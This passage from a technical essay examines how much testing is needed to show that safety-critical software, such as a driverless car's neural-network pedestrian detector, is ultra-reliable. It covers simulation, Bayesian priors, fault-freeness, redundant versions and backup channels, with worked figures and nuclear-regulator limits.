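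The same problem affects the car as a whole. *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (2018) gives the example of a car that runs a red light to escape an out-of-control truck behind it. Whether running the light is correct depends on how much it endangers other people and on exceptions that a specification may not contain. The paper therefore proposes estimating the probability of a dangerously short time to collision instead of trying to prove that the car always behaves correctly.

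### The simulator as the limit

A failure probability estimated in simulation is the probability of failure in the simulated world. Feng and colleagues call their estimates "unbiased", meaning that the accelerated tests agree on average with tests in their simulated natural traffic. Speeding up the tests does not show whether that traffic matches real roads. If the simulator leaves out a dangerous situation, importance sampling still converges on the wrong probability, just with fewer tests.

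Liu and colleagues compared their simulated traffic with police records from Michigan and found similar crash rates, 2.93 and 3.00 per million miles respectively. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (2026) describes how the researchers scaled the rates of simulated human errors to fit crash data, assuming that doubling the rate of an error doubles the crashes it causes. A close match was therefore to be expected, and it does not show that simulated drivers react realistically to an automated car that brakes or hesitates in unfamiliar ways.

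For a learned component, the simulated images matter even more than the simulated traffic. Liu and colleagues bypassed Autoware's perception software and gave the car the true positions of all surrounding objects, so a pedestrian detector would never have run in their test. They name simulated sensor data and human behaviour as the two main sources of difference between simulation and reality, and suggest adding a sensor simulator later. To test a pedestrian detector in simulation, a carmaker must generate artificial images, and the network may respond to details of real images, such as glare on a wet lens, that the image generator does not reproduce.

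A simulator is more trustworthy for finding failures than for ruling them out. If the simulated car hits a pedestrian, engineers can repeat the situation on a test track with a dummy and see whether the real car does the same. A simulated drive without an accident gives them nothing specific to check. *Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems* (2026) uses a cheap simulator to look for failures in this way, choosing which situations to run in a limited number of expensive tests. The method found more failures, and more varied ones, than random testing.

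To turn a clean simulation into a claim about the real car, the carmaker has to allow for the simulator's errors. Let d be the probability that the detector misses a pedestrian in a real emergency but detects the same person in the simulated version. Then

real probability of failure ≤ simulated probability of failure + d

The detector's target of one miss in 100,000 requires d to be below 10^-5, even if the simulated detector never misses anyone. The carmaker can limit some errors by other means, for example by measuring braking distances on a track. But it can't similarly measure how every pedestrian looks in every light, especially in situations nobody has seen yet. Without such a measurement, showing at 95% confidence that d is below 10^-5 takes about 300,000 real emergencies in which no such disagreement occurs. Collecting them takes 30 million hours of driving, the same as testing the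 detector on the road without a simulator.

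## Whether prior evidence can replace test hours

Before the first test drive, a carmaker already has some evidence about its pedestrian detector, such as how its engineers worked and how their earlier products performed. The fourth premise of the 1993 argument is that such evidence cannot make up for missing test hours. We can check this premise with Bayesian methods, which express the earlier evidence as a prior and combine it with the test result.

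### How belief and test hours combine

Littlewood and Strigini describe the observer's prior with a gamma distribution, a family of curves with two adjustable numbers, a and b. It gives each failure rate r a weight proportional to r^(a−1) × e^(−br), and its average is a/b. Holding this prior is like having already seen a failures in b hours. A test of t0 hours with x failures changes a to a + x and b to b + t0. If nothing failed, the chance of surviving a further t hours is

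((b + t0) / (b + t0 + t))^a

Setting a = 1 and b = 0 gives the earlier formula for an observer who starts from ignorance.

Suppose a system must have a median time to failure of a million hours, meaning a 50% chance of running that long without failing, and the developers can test it for only 1,000 hours. If an observer's prior for the failure rate is a gamma distribution with shape a = 0.11 and rate parameter b = 837.2, a test without failures raises that chance from 45.8% to the required 50%. With a = 0.5 and b = 332,333, the chance rises from 49.9% to 50%. Littlewood and Strigini conclude that anyone who believes the system meets the requirement after 1,000 hours of testing must have believed it at the start.

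That is slightly too strong. A system that runs for 1,001,000 hours has to survive the first 1,000, so for any prior

belief after the test = prior belief in 1,001,000 hours / prior belief in passing the test

An observer who gave the system a 50% chance of failing the test needs only a 25% prior belief that its failure rate is low enough to reach 50% after it passes. (A gamma prior with a = 0.1003 and b = 1 fits this case.) A clean test is informative only if the observer thought a failure was likely. Developers of flight controls should already be nearly certain that their software will run for 1,000 hours without failing, so the test adds almost nothing for them, and their belief has to come from something other than the test.

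### Sources of strong belief

One source is the developer's record. Suppose a development method has produced n systems and all n achieved the required reliability. If the projects are independent, each has the same chance of success, and the observer began with no opinion about that chance, then the probability that the next project succeeds is

(n + 1) / (n + 2)

After ten successes in ten projects, the probability that the next system also succeeds is 11/12, or about 92%. Raising it to 95% takes 18 successes with no failures, and raising it to 99% takes 98.

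Littlewood and Strigini consider even this optimistic, because the new project may differ from the old ones in some way that matters. They ask whether an automatic landing system is similar to a fly-by-wire system, and point out that no measure of similarity exists. Nobody can count a project as a success until its product has been in service for a very long time.

Another source of prior evidence is stepwise improvement. Engineers change one weak part of a trusted design, show that the new part is better than the old one, and leave the result in service long enough to build a record before changing anything else. This works when the parts interact in simple ways. But even in mechanical structures, reinforcing one part can shift the strain to another that was not designed for it. The method suits neural networks poorly, because retraining one is far from a small, contained change.

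A mathematical proof can fall short as evidence of reliability in two ways. First, the person or software that produced it may have made a mistake, and if so, the true failure rate could be anything from very low to very high. Better tools can reduce this risk. Second, the proof applies to a formal description of the program and its surroundings, which may not match the real world. Bridge builders allow for such mismatches by making the bridge stronger than the calculations require, but software has no equivalent safety margin. In 1993, Littlewood and Strigini expected that proofs might one day give practically complete assurance for small, well-understood problems, but they knew of no such problem yet.

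Combining the development record with test results helps only a little, because the record supports modest prior confidence and the test adds a modest amount more.

### The worst prior that fits the evidence

Experts might be able to defend "I am 90% sure that the failure probability is below one in 10,000", but they can rarely justify a complete prior distribution. An analyst who picks a convenient distribution that fits the experts' statement adds assumptions that nobody has argued for.

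Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, show how much the assumed shape of a prior can affect the testing required. With a prior that gives every failure probability equal weight, 4,602 failure-free demands are enough for 99% confidence that the software will handle the next 46. They then kept only the total probability that this prior assigns to each of three ranges of failure probability, and looked for the worst prior with the same three totals. The requirement rose to between 39,000 and 47,000 demands, depending on where they drew the boundaries, so most of the apparent evidence in the first calculation had come from the prior's exact shape.

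Searching for the worst prior that agrees with a partial belief is called conservative Bayesian inference. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, apply it to an expert who is sure, except for a doubt x, that the probability of failure on demand is at most y. In the worst case, the probability is exactly y if the expert is right and 1 if the expert is wrong. The chance of failure on the next demand is then

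y × (1 − x) + x

If an expert is 99% confident that the probability of failure is no higher than 0.0005, the worst-case probability of failure is 0.010495, about 20 times that limit. To claim 0.001 without any testing, an expert needs 99.91% confidence in a limit of 0.0001.

After a short test of 50 failure-free demands, the same expert can claim a much lower probability of failure per demand, 0.000573. A system that always fails would have failed the first demand, so the worst case is no longer that the expert's doubt falls on such a system. The worst case is now a failure probability of about 1/50, because a much worse system would probably have failed the test and a much better one would do little harm. The doubt now adds only about 0.00007 to the claim.

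The claimed probability of failure never falls below 0.0005, however many failure-free demands follow, because the expert gave no reason to believe it is lower. Prior evidence can therefore replace a great deal of testing for claims somewhat weaker than what the expert already believes, but it cannot replace any testing for stronger claims.

### Fewer miles for driverless cars

*Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) applies the method to the RAND problem of showing that driverless cars cause no more deaths per mile than human drivers do. The assessor has a prior confidence θ that the cars have reached an engineering goal ε of 1.09 × 10^-10 deaths per mile, a hundredth of the human rate p, and wants to be 95% sure that the cars' rate is below p.

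With no deaths, the worst prior puts θ exactly at ε and the rest just above p. A car at the goal survives n miles with probability e^(−εn), and a car at the human rate with probability e^(−pn). The assessor reaches 95% when the first possibility has become 19 times as likely as the second, which takes

n = ln(19 × (1 − θ) / θ) / (p − ε)

| Prior confidence that the cars are 100 times safer than people | Miles without a death |
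|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million |
| 50% | 273 million |
| 80% | 144 million |
| 90% | 69 million |
| 95% | none |

RAND's figure was 275 million miles, so a prior confidence of 90% saves 206 million miles and shortens the test for RAND's fleet of 100 cars from 12.5 years to about three. An assessor whose prior confidence is below about 50% needs more miles than RAND's figure. The last row is a reason for caution about the method, because an assessor who is 95% sure that the cars are a hundred times safer than people is already at least 95% sure that they are no worse.

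A single death can also eliminate the saving. For a limit of 4.12 × 10^-9 deaths per mile, a little over a third of the human rate, an assessor who began 90% confident that the car meets the goal needs 3.88 billion test miles if one death occurs, compared with 1.15 billion for an assessor who gives all rates equal weight. The first assessor needs more because they also assumed that no car can have a death rate below 10^-15 per mile, since tyres and engines sometimes fail. In the worst case, a car that meets the goal has exactly this minimum rate, so a death is almost impossible unless the car misses the goal. By the same formula, a minimum of 10^-11 would reduce the requirement to about 1.6 billion miles, while with a minimum of zero no distance would be enough.

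In the extended version of their paper, Zhao and colleagues ask how much of the record carries over to a new software version. Suppose the old version has driven 69 million miles without a death. If the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse, it needs no further miles. At 99% certainty it needs about 19 million, and at 80% about 170 million. A new car that starts with 90% confidence in the engineering goal needs only 69 million, because that is a stronger belief than 80% certainty that the new version is no worse than the old one. A carmaker that retrains its network every week would have to be very sure each time that the retraining did no harm.

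All of this depends on the basis for the 90% belief. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing it on separate safety subsystems rather than on the neural networks. These subsystems do something simple, such as stopping the car, and engineers can verify them by conventional methods. Zhao and colleagues give no example of a car for which anyone has justified such a belief, and the 2019 paper calls the question of how to support strong enough priors "an unsolved problem".

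### The probability that software has no dangerous fault

A prior can do much more if it includes some chance that the failure rate is exactly zero. Bertolino and Strigini (1998), in *Assessing the Risk due to Software Faults*, describe a debate over critical software between those who demand statistics from realistic testing and those who demand convincing signs that the software is free of faults. A probability that the software is fault-free connects the two positions.

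Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, define "fault-free" as having no faults that could cause failures of the severity in question, so harmless bugs do not count. Let f be the probability that the software is fault-free, and q the probability that it fails on a given demand if it is not. The chance of surviving n demands is

f + (1 − f) × (1 − q)^n

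The second term shrinks as n grows, but the first does not. If f is 0.99, an aircraft fleet has at least a 99% chance of surviving its whole lifetime, whether it makes a million flights or a billion. Belief in a particular non-zero failure rate, however low, gives no such lower bound that holds for any number of flights.

Failure-free operation raises f, the probability that the software is fault-free, because faulty software would sometimes fail. Suppose f starts at 90%, and a faulty version would fail once in 1,000 flights. After 3,000 clean flights, f rises to 99.5%. If a faulty version would fail only once in a million flights, the same record leaves f at about 90%. So a clean run of this length cannot distinguish fault-free software from software that fails extremely rarely.

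A fault too rare to appear in the test is also unlikely to appear soon afterwards, so missing it matters less than it seems for predicting the next period of use. *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions* (Strigini and Povyakalo, 2013) combines a prior belief in fault-freeness with evidence from failure-free testing. The table gives the chance that software will survive a further period after a clean run. The two rows with a belief in fault-freeness each use the worst possible value of q.

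| Prior belief | Next period as long as the clean run | 10 times as long | 1,000 times as long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance (all rates equally likely) | 50% | 9% | 0.1% |
| 90% probability of fault-freeness | 97.4% | 92.7% | 90.1% |
| 99% probability of fault-freeness | 99.7% | 99.3% | 99.0% |

Rushby and colleagues think this explains how aircraft certification works in practice. An aircraft type may make 10^8 to 10^9 flights in its lifetime but only about 1,000 test flights before approval. At first, the regulator needs enough confidence only for six months of flying with a few aircraft, rather than for the whole lifetime. If those months pass without failure, they support confidence in the next six months with a larger fleet.

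This is an exception to the fourth premise if someone can justify f. Rushby and colleagues propose asking certifiers how many of 100 systems developed to the aviation standard would ever fail because of a given type of flaw, or counting how many systems in service have never failed because of one. They admit both approaches have weaknesses. *Conservative claims for the probability of perfection of a software-based system* (2018) also starts from the operating experience of similar earlier systems. By the formula for development records, a belief of 99% requires 98 systems, all of them fault-free.

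Code reviews, strict development rules and proofs all aim to remove faults or show that there are none, so they suit a claim that a system is free of faults. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) argue that such practices are evidence for perfection rather than for any particular failure rate above zero. Bishop and colleagues likewise expect experts to be more comfortable saying that the developers of a simple, partly verified system may have "got it completely right" than saying that a system too complex to be correct will fail extremely rarely.

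### Neural networks

A pedestrian detector belongs to the second type. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) assume that the failure probability of a classifier in a driverless car cannot fall below some small positive value. They cite an evaluation of 16 pedestrian detectors on six datasets that found persistent errors, and note that a network only approximates an unknown function from limited data.

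Even if fault-freeness concerns only dangerous failures, the carmaker has no evidence for assigning it a probability, because there is no specification of "pedestrian" to prove it against. A detector could make errors every hour without ever missing anyone for long enough to matter, but one dangerous miss would reduce any probability of fault-freeness to zero.

Without a claim that the component is fault-free, the assessor has to defend a belief in a particular low failure rate, and the worst-case results become harsh. In one example from the 2026 paper, the assessor is 90% confident that a safety monitor is wrong in at most 1.09 × 10^-10 of its decisions. The records distinguish missed hazards from false alarms. If the assessor can justify a minimum error rate only for the two kinds combined, a single failure permanently reduces that confidence to zero. A good monitor might never make that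 kind of error, so the failure counts as proof that this one is bad. With a separate minimum for each kind, confidence can recover, but slowly. After about 9 × 10^11 correct decisions and one failure, the monitor needs another 10^13 correct decisions, roughly a thousand times as many as it would if the records did not identify the kind of error. Less detailed records can therefore make a system look safer, even in an analysis meant to be cautious.

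Salako and Muhammad also examine an assessor who doubts that successive decisions are independent. As the run without failures gets longer, the assessor's confidence in the classifier first rises and then falls towards zero, because a long spell of easy conditions becomes a better explanation for the run than a reliable classifier.

Suppose, despite these problems, that the carmaker is 90% sure that its detector misses at most one person in a million, ten times better than its target. By Zhao and colleagues' formula, 83,000 emergencies without a miss would then be enough for 95% confidence in the target, which reduces the driving needed from 30 million hours to 8.3 million.

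To base the 90% on its own record, the carmaker would need eight earlier detectors that had all achieved one miss in a million emergencies. Demonstrating that rate for one detector at 95% confidence takes 3 million emergencies, or 300 million hours, so all eight would take 2.4 billion hours. That is about a hundred times the 22 million hours of testing that the record would save on the new detector.

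## Whether redundant versions reduce the testing needed

Engineers have long built reliable hardware from less reliable parts by installing several of each and taking a majority vote of their outputs. Two working processors outvote a third that has failed. Identical copies of a program do not protect against a software fault in this way, because they all fail on the same input. In N-version programming, separate teams therefore write different programs to the same specification. Ideally, each version would need only moderate reliability, which a test can demonstrate, and voting would reduce the system's failure rate to the required level.

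### The independence calculation

Suppose three versions run once a second, and each gives a wrong answer with probability p = 10^-6 per execution. The system fails when two or more versions fail on the same input, which is a coincident failure. If the versions fail independently, the probability of this is

3p² − 2p³ ≈ 3 × 10^-12 per execution

or 1.08 × 10^-8 per hour. Butler and Finelli use this example to show why the assumption of independence is so attractive. Demonstrating 10^-6 per execution at 95% confidence takes 3 million executions without a failure, or 35 days, and all three versions can run at once. Demonstrating 1.08 × 10^-8 per hour directly would take about 280 million hours, or 32,000 years.

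Without independence, the voted system's probability of failure in an hour could be anywhere from zero to 5.4 × 10^-3. This maximum is half the chance that at least one version fails, which is about 10^-2, because every system failure needs two wrong versions. A single version fails with a probability of only 3.6 × 10^-3 per hour, so in the worst case the voted system is less reliable than one program running alone.

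### Why coincident failures need their own test

Let E1, E2 and E3 be the events that each version fails on a given input. Whether or not the versions are independent,

P(system fails) = P(E1 and E2) + P(E1 and E3) + P(E2 and E3) − 2 × P(E1 and E2 and E3)

and each pair can be written as

P(E1 and E2) = P(E1) × P(E2) + excess

If the versions fail independently, the excess is zero. The product is tiny because it multiplies two small numbers, but any excess is added in full. If one in 1,000 of the first version's failures coincides with a failure of the second, that pair alone causes 3.6 × 10^-6 system failures per hour, over 300 times the figure calculated by assuming independence.

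The three-version system fails whenever any two versions fail together, so the probability that a given pair fails together can't be greater than the probability that the system fails. To keep the system below 10^-9 failures per hour, each pair must have fewer than 10^-9 coincident failures per hour. Showing this by testing takes 3 billion hours, as many as if the three versions were a single program.

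Butler and Finelli concede that someone might discover a formula for calculating how often redundant versions will fail together from quantities measured in a short test. They see little hope of deriving one from basic laws, since the errors originate in programmers' minds. Confirming such a formula by experiment would require testing many ultra-reliable multi-version systems for over 100,000 years each.

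They also show that versions can appear independent even in a long test. Suppose each version fails at a rate of 10^-5 per hour and coincident failures occur at 10^-7 per hour. In 100 years of testing, each version fails about nine times, but there is a 92% chance that no two ever fail together. A tester who concludes that the versions are independent will claim a rate of about 3 × 10^-10 coincident failures per hour, when the true rate is more than 300 times higher.

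### The Knight and Leveson experiment

Coincident failures are much easier to observe in less reliable programs. For *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, published in 1986, Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two American universities each write their own version of a program that had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The students were not allowed to discuss the work with each other, and each version had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 versions on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

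In Knight and Leveson's experiment, six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of inputs. If the programs had failed independently, two or more would have failed together on about 127 inputs, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), a blog post. The actual number was 1,255, and on two inputs eight programs failed at once. Knight and Leveson rejected independence at the 99% confidence level, with a test statistic of 100.51 against a threshold of 2.33.

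About half of the faults appeared in more than one program. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in exact arithmetic but not at a computer's limited precision. Others checked whether three points lie on a straight line but forgot one of the two ways this can happen. Faults common to several programs appeared at both universities, so shared teaching is unlikely to explain them.

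Knight and Leveson's experiment covered one problem and programs of at most about 1,000 lines, and they did not conclude that N-version programming is useless. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, report that majority-vote groups of three programs from the experiment were on average about ten times as reliable as single programs. But some groups were considerably less reliable than some single programs, so the average does not support a claim about any particular system.

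Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI systems as the programmers. They obtained 48 acceptable programs in three programming languages, using tools from several companies. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with 115 expected if the programs failed independently. Many programs made the same geometrical error of calculating the circle through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them.

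Voting in groups of three cut the average number of failures from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group, which Ron and colleagues consider strong evidence that the method is useful. However, one program failed 10,469 times and accounts for over half of the single-program average, which would have been 173 without it. They also report that 11,844 of the 17,296 possible groups never failed. But 10,296 of these contained at least two of the 27 programs that never failed by themselves, so they could not fail as a group. Voting therefore protected well against one unusually bad program, but much less well against mistakes that several programs shared.

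### Inputs that are hard for every version

Programs can fail together even if their authors never influenced each other. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, explain this with a model in which some inputs are harder than others. Let θ be the difficulty of an input, meaning the chance that a newly written version gets it wrong. Two teams that work separately both fail on that input with probability θ². Averaged over all inputs in real use, this gives

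P(both fail) = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

The first term is the result under independence. The second is zero only if every input is equally hard.

Littlewood and colleagues illustrate the model with a system that has only five possible inputs.

| Input | Share of real use | Chance that one version fails | Chance that both of two versions fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.1% | 0.1 | 0.01 |
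| 3 | 0.4% | 0.6 | 0.36 |
| 4 | 0.45% | 0.7 | 0.49 |
| 5 | 0.05% | 0.3 | 0.09 |
| Weighted average | | 0.0058 | 0.0037 |

If the two versions failed independently, both would fail with probability 0.0058², or 0.000034. The true figure is 110 times higher. When one version fails, the input must be one of the four hard inputs, so the other version also fails 64% of the time. The second version therefore prevents only about a third of failures, instead of more than 99%.

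Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, propose having the teams use different methods, so that inputs that are hard for one team may be easy for the other. The variance in the formula then becomes a covariance, which can be negative, so in theory the versions could fail together even less often than if they failed independently. This is a good reason to use different methods, but it does not give an assessor a joint failure rate, because estimating the difficulty of even one input would require many versions written with each method.

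Manufacturers disagree about whether the benefit of diverse software outweighs its drawbacks. Airbus used it in the flight controls of the A320, A330 and A340. Littlewood and colleagues report that Boeing decided against it for the 777 because keeping the teams apart would have restricted the communication between software and system engineers that helps them catch mistakes in the requirements.

### Errors shared by neural networks

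A carmaker could train two pedestrian detectors and have the car brake when either one reports a person. But a person in dark clothing on an unlit road is hard for both to detect, and if the networks were trained on similar images, both training sets will have included few such people.

Most of the recent measurements of shared errors come from language models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that when two models both answered a question wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time on one dataset and 60% on another, at least about twice the baseline rates. More accurate models had more similar errors, and *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found the same trend. Replacing both networks with more accurate ones may therefore reduce the number of failures but increase the share that coincide.

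Models from different companies also make similar errors. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of three companies' models had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. Voting can also be less accurate than using the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but there was no way to tell which one from the vote.

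Exam questions and forecasts are very different from street scenes, so these figures don't carry over to pedestrian detectors. *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models* (2025) also found strongly correlated errors between two neural networks that predicted house prices, so the problem is not confined to language models. For detectors, *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection* (2026) proposes measuring the reliability of a group of networks object by object. A carmaker needs this detail because two networks can both make an error in the same image without missing the same person.

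### Separate tests for cameras and radar

Mobileye tries to avoid shared errors by building one perception system that uses only cameras and another that uses only radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. The company argues that it can validate each system separately with far less driving than a single combined system would need. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues gave the mathematical argument in a 2017 paper, where they calculated that a target of 10^-9 would require about 10^5 test examples for each system instead of 10^9.

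The reduction in testing is similarly large for the pedestrian detector, which is allowed to miss one person in 100,000. If the camera system and the radar-lidar system each independently miss one person in 316, both miss the same person once in 100,000 emergencies. Showing a rate of one in 316 at 95% confidence takes about 950 emergencies without a miss, or 95,000 hours of driving. A carmaker can test both systems on the same drives, so it needs 95,000 hours instead of 30 million. The limit shown for each system has a 5% chance of being wrong, so confidence that both limits hold is at least 90%.

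The result is extremely sensitive to correlation. If each system misses a person with probability p, and the correlation between their misses is ρ, then

P(both miss) = p² + ρ × p × (1 − p)

| Correlation between misses (ρ) | People missed by both systems | Compared with the target |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 100,000 | on target |
| 0.001 | 1 in 76,000 | 1.3 times |
| 0.01 | 1 in 24,000 | 4 times |
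| 0.1 | 1 in 3,100 | 33 times |
| 0.5 | 1 in 630 | 160 times |

Physical differences between sensors are a good reason to expect a low correlation between their failures. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that metal objects can confuse radar but not cameras, while bad weather affects cameras more than radar. They also allow some correlation, provided the probability that both systems fail together is at most a fixed multiple of the product of their separate failure probabilities. But the carmaker has to know that multiple, and it could be large. Suppose 1% of emergencies happen in heavy snow, where each system misses 30% of people, and neither misses anyone in other conditions. Each system then misses 0.3% of people overall and meets its limit of one in 316. Even if the misses are independent within the snowy emergencies, both systems miss the same 9% of people there, which is one in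 1,100 overall, or 90 times the target.

To check independence directly, the carmaker can count how many of the people missed by the camera system the other system missed too. Showing that this share is at most one in 316 takes about 950 camera misses. If the camera system misses one person in 316 emergencies and an emergency occurs once in 100 hours, collecting that many misses takes 30 million hours, the same as testing the two systems together. Mobileye's argument is sound if independence is known in advance, but testing the systems separately provides no evidence of independence.

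Two systems help engineers find faults, because whenever they disagree, at least one is wrong. But if both overlook the same person, they don't disagree, so comparing them doesn't reveal the fault. Knight and Leveson made the same objection to earlier experiments that treated a program's output as correct whenever a second program agreed with it.

### A complex channel with a simple backup

A different kind of redundancy lets an assessor multiply two probabilities without assuming that failures are independent. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, consider a protection system with two channels, either of which can bring about a safe state. Channel A is complex and will sometimes fail, while channel B is so simple that it may have no dangerous faults. The idea came from the Sizewell B reactor, which had a software-based primary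 system with about 100,000 lines of code and a much simpler hard-wired secondary system.

Let pA be the probability that channel A fails on a demand, and pB the probability that channel B has at least one dangerous fault. The system can fail only if A fails and B is faulty. Littlewood and Rushby make the pessimistic assumption that a faulty B fails every time A does. Then

P(system fails) ≤ P(A fails and B is faulty) = pA × pB

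The two probabilities can be multiplied because they describe different kinds of event. Whether A fails depends on the demand, and a hard demand makes failure more likely. Whether B contains a fault is fixed once its design is finished, so it is the same for every demand. If pA and pB are known, learning that B is faulty does not change the chance that A fails on the next demand. This reasoning would not work if both channels were certain to have faults, because a hard demand could make both fail.

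In practice, assessors have to estimate pA and pB, and one mistake can affect both estimates. For example, the designers of both channels may have misunderstood the same safety requirement. Littlewood and Rushby therefore add a probability C for causes of failure common to both channels:

P(system fails) ≤ C + pA × pB

With C = 10^-5, pA = 10^-3 and pB = 10^-2, the result is 2 × 10^-5. Making B ten times less likely to have a fault (pB = 10^-3) lowers the result only to 1.1 × 10^-5, nearly all of it from C. *Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture* gives a similar example. British nuclear assessors do not accept a value of C below 10^-5, and under that limit the calculation cannot show ultra-high reliability for any two-channel system.

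A 2005 incident shows why C deserves caution. Two engines of an Airbus A340 stopped over Europe because the tanks feeding them were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. The computer that controlled fuel transfer could not send its commands to the pumps. A separate device measured the fuel level and could warn the crew, but the warning system used its signal only if both fuel computers had failed. The designers had misjudged when a fuel computer should count as healthy, and that mistake disabled the backup as well.

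Littlewood and Povyakalo, in *Conservative reasoning about epistemic uncertainty for the probability of failure on demand*, show how to combine the estimates without assuming that the assessor's doubts about them are unrelated. The assessor multiplies the claimed bounds and adds the doubts. Someone who is 95% sure that pA is below 10^-4 and 90% sure that pB is below 10^-4 can be 85% sure that the system's failure probability is below 10^-8, but a 15% doubt is still far too large for a safety-critical system.

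For systems that run continuously, Burns and Littlewood, in *Reasoning about the Reliability of Multi-Version, Diverse Real-Time Systems*, replace pA with a failure rate per hour. They apply the result only to failures in which a computer delivers its output too late. If the main channel misses a deadline once in 10,000 hours and the backup has a 1 in 1,000 chance of ever missing one, the system's failure rate is at most 10^-7 per hour. Demonstrating the main channel's rate takes 30,000 hours of testing, instead of the 30 million needed to demonstrate 10^-7 per hour directly.

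The pedestrian detector could be channel A, with a simple emergency brake as channel B. To meet the target of one miss in 100,000 emergencies, the carmaker might claim

C + pA × pB = 5 × 10^-6 + 10^-3 × 5 × 10^-3 = 10^-5

The network is now allowed to miss one person in 1,000. Demonstrating this at 95% confidence takes 3,000 emergencies without a miss. That means 300,000 hours of driving, a hundredth of the original test, which a hundred cars could complete in about four months.

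In return, the carmaker has to justify a 99.5% probability that the brake will never fail to stop for a person in an emergency. Littlewood and Rushby think thorough verification can support values of pB between 10^-2 and 10^-4, but they admit nobody has experience in assessing such probabilities. The evidence would have to include a precise specification, a proof that the software meets it, and tests without a single failure, since even one failure would force the carmaker to replace the channel. The claim also covers the sensor, so a brake with flawless software does not qualify if its radar occasionally fails to detect a child.

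A second neural network cannot replace the brake as the backup, because it almost certainly has dangerous faults, so its pB would be close to 1. The backup needs a task that engineers can specify completely, such as stopping for any solid object within a measured distance.

A backup brake may also stop the car for a harmless object. This false alarm can be dangerous, whereas an unnecessary reactor shutdown is expensive but safe. Because either channel can trigger the brakes, their false alarm rates add up instead of multiplying. The carmaker would therefore need separate evidence, from ordinary driving as well as emergencies, that the backup rarely brakes without a reason.

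## What can be claimed for a neural network in a high-integrity role

A carmaker that cannot test its pedestrian detector for 30 million hours still has to decide what to claim for it. Regulators and engineers have dealt with this by capping the reliability that can be claimed, requiring good development practice instead of a number, giving up claims of very low failure rates, adding a simple backup, and releasing systems gradually. How much each would help the carmaker depends on what a realistic test can show.

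### A year of testing with 100 cars

Suppose 100 cars drive day and night for a year with the final version of the detector, and nobody finds a dangerous failure. The cars accumulate 876,000 hours, and the zero-failure bound at 95% confidence is

3.0 / 876,000 = 3.4 × 10^-6 per hour

or one dangerous failure in about 290,000 hours. The detector's target is 10^-7, so the bound is 34 times too high. With one emergency in 100 hours, the cars meet 8,760 emergencies, which gives a bound of 3.4 × 10^-4 on the probability of missing a person. The target there is 10^-5, so the gap is the same. If the cars drove only eight hours a day on 250 days, the bound would be 150 times too high.

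| True failure rate | Compared with the target | Chance of a clean year |
|---|---|---|
| 10^-7 per hour | on target | 92% |
| 10^-6 per hour | 10 times too high | 42% |
| 3.4 × 10^-6 per hour | 34 times too high | 5% |
| 10^-5 per hour | 100 times too high | 0.02% |

A clean year of testing therefore rules out a very bad detector, but it is weak evidence against one ten times too dangerous. If 100,000 customers each drive for an hour a day, a detector that exactly meets the target fails dangerously three or four times a year and kills someone about once every three years. A detector at the upper bound fails dangerously 125 times a year and kills about 12 people.

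Under IEC 61508, a rate of 3.4 × 10^-6 meets only SIL 1. A carmaker that uses the table in Annex D, which Daniels and Tudor reproduce, cannot reach even SIL 1, because the table requires 3 million failure-free hours at that level.

### A cap on the claim

One solution is to design the plant or vehicle so that it does not need ultra-reliable software. Littlewood and Strigini gave the example of the British nuclear industry, whose guidelines in 1993 did not allow a probability of failure on demand below 10^-4 to be assumed for safety-critical software.

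Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) still applies this limit. *Computer Based Safety Systems* (2023), ONR's guide for its inspectors, gives 10^-4 as the lowest figure that anyone can justifiably claim for a single computer-based safety system. ONR would consider a lower figure if software engineering improved enough to support one. The guide's next major review is due in December 2026.

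Without a robust justification, ONR lets developers claim only that the system will fail on no more than about three demands in ten. To claim anything better, they have to show high quality at every stage of development, and people who did not build the system have to examine it thoroughly. ONR also highly recommends statistical testing. Claiming a failure probability of 10^-4 per demand at 99% confidence takes about 46,000 tests without a failure, each starting with the system in an identical state. Even with that evidence, ONR expects the system to follow the practices for SIL 4, although IEC 61508 extends the SIL 4 band down to 10^-5.

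For systems that run continuously, the limit is 10^-4 dangerous failures per year. That is about 10^-8 per hour, which is ultra-high reliability. Demonstrating it at 95% confidence would take 30,000 years of operation without a dangerous failure. ONR does not accept statistical testing for continuous systems, so a claim at this limit must rest mainly on how the developers built and checked the software.

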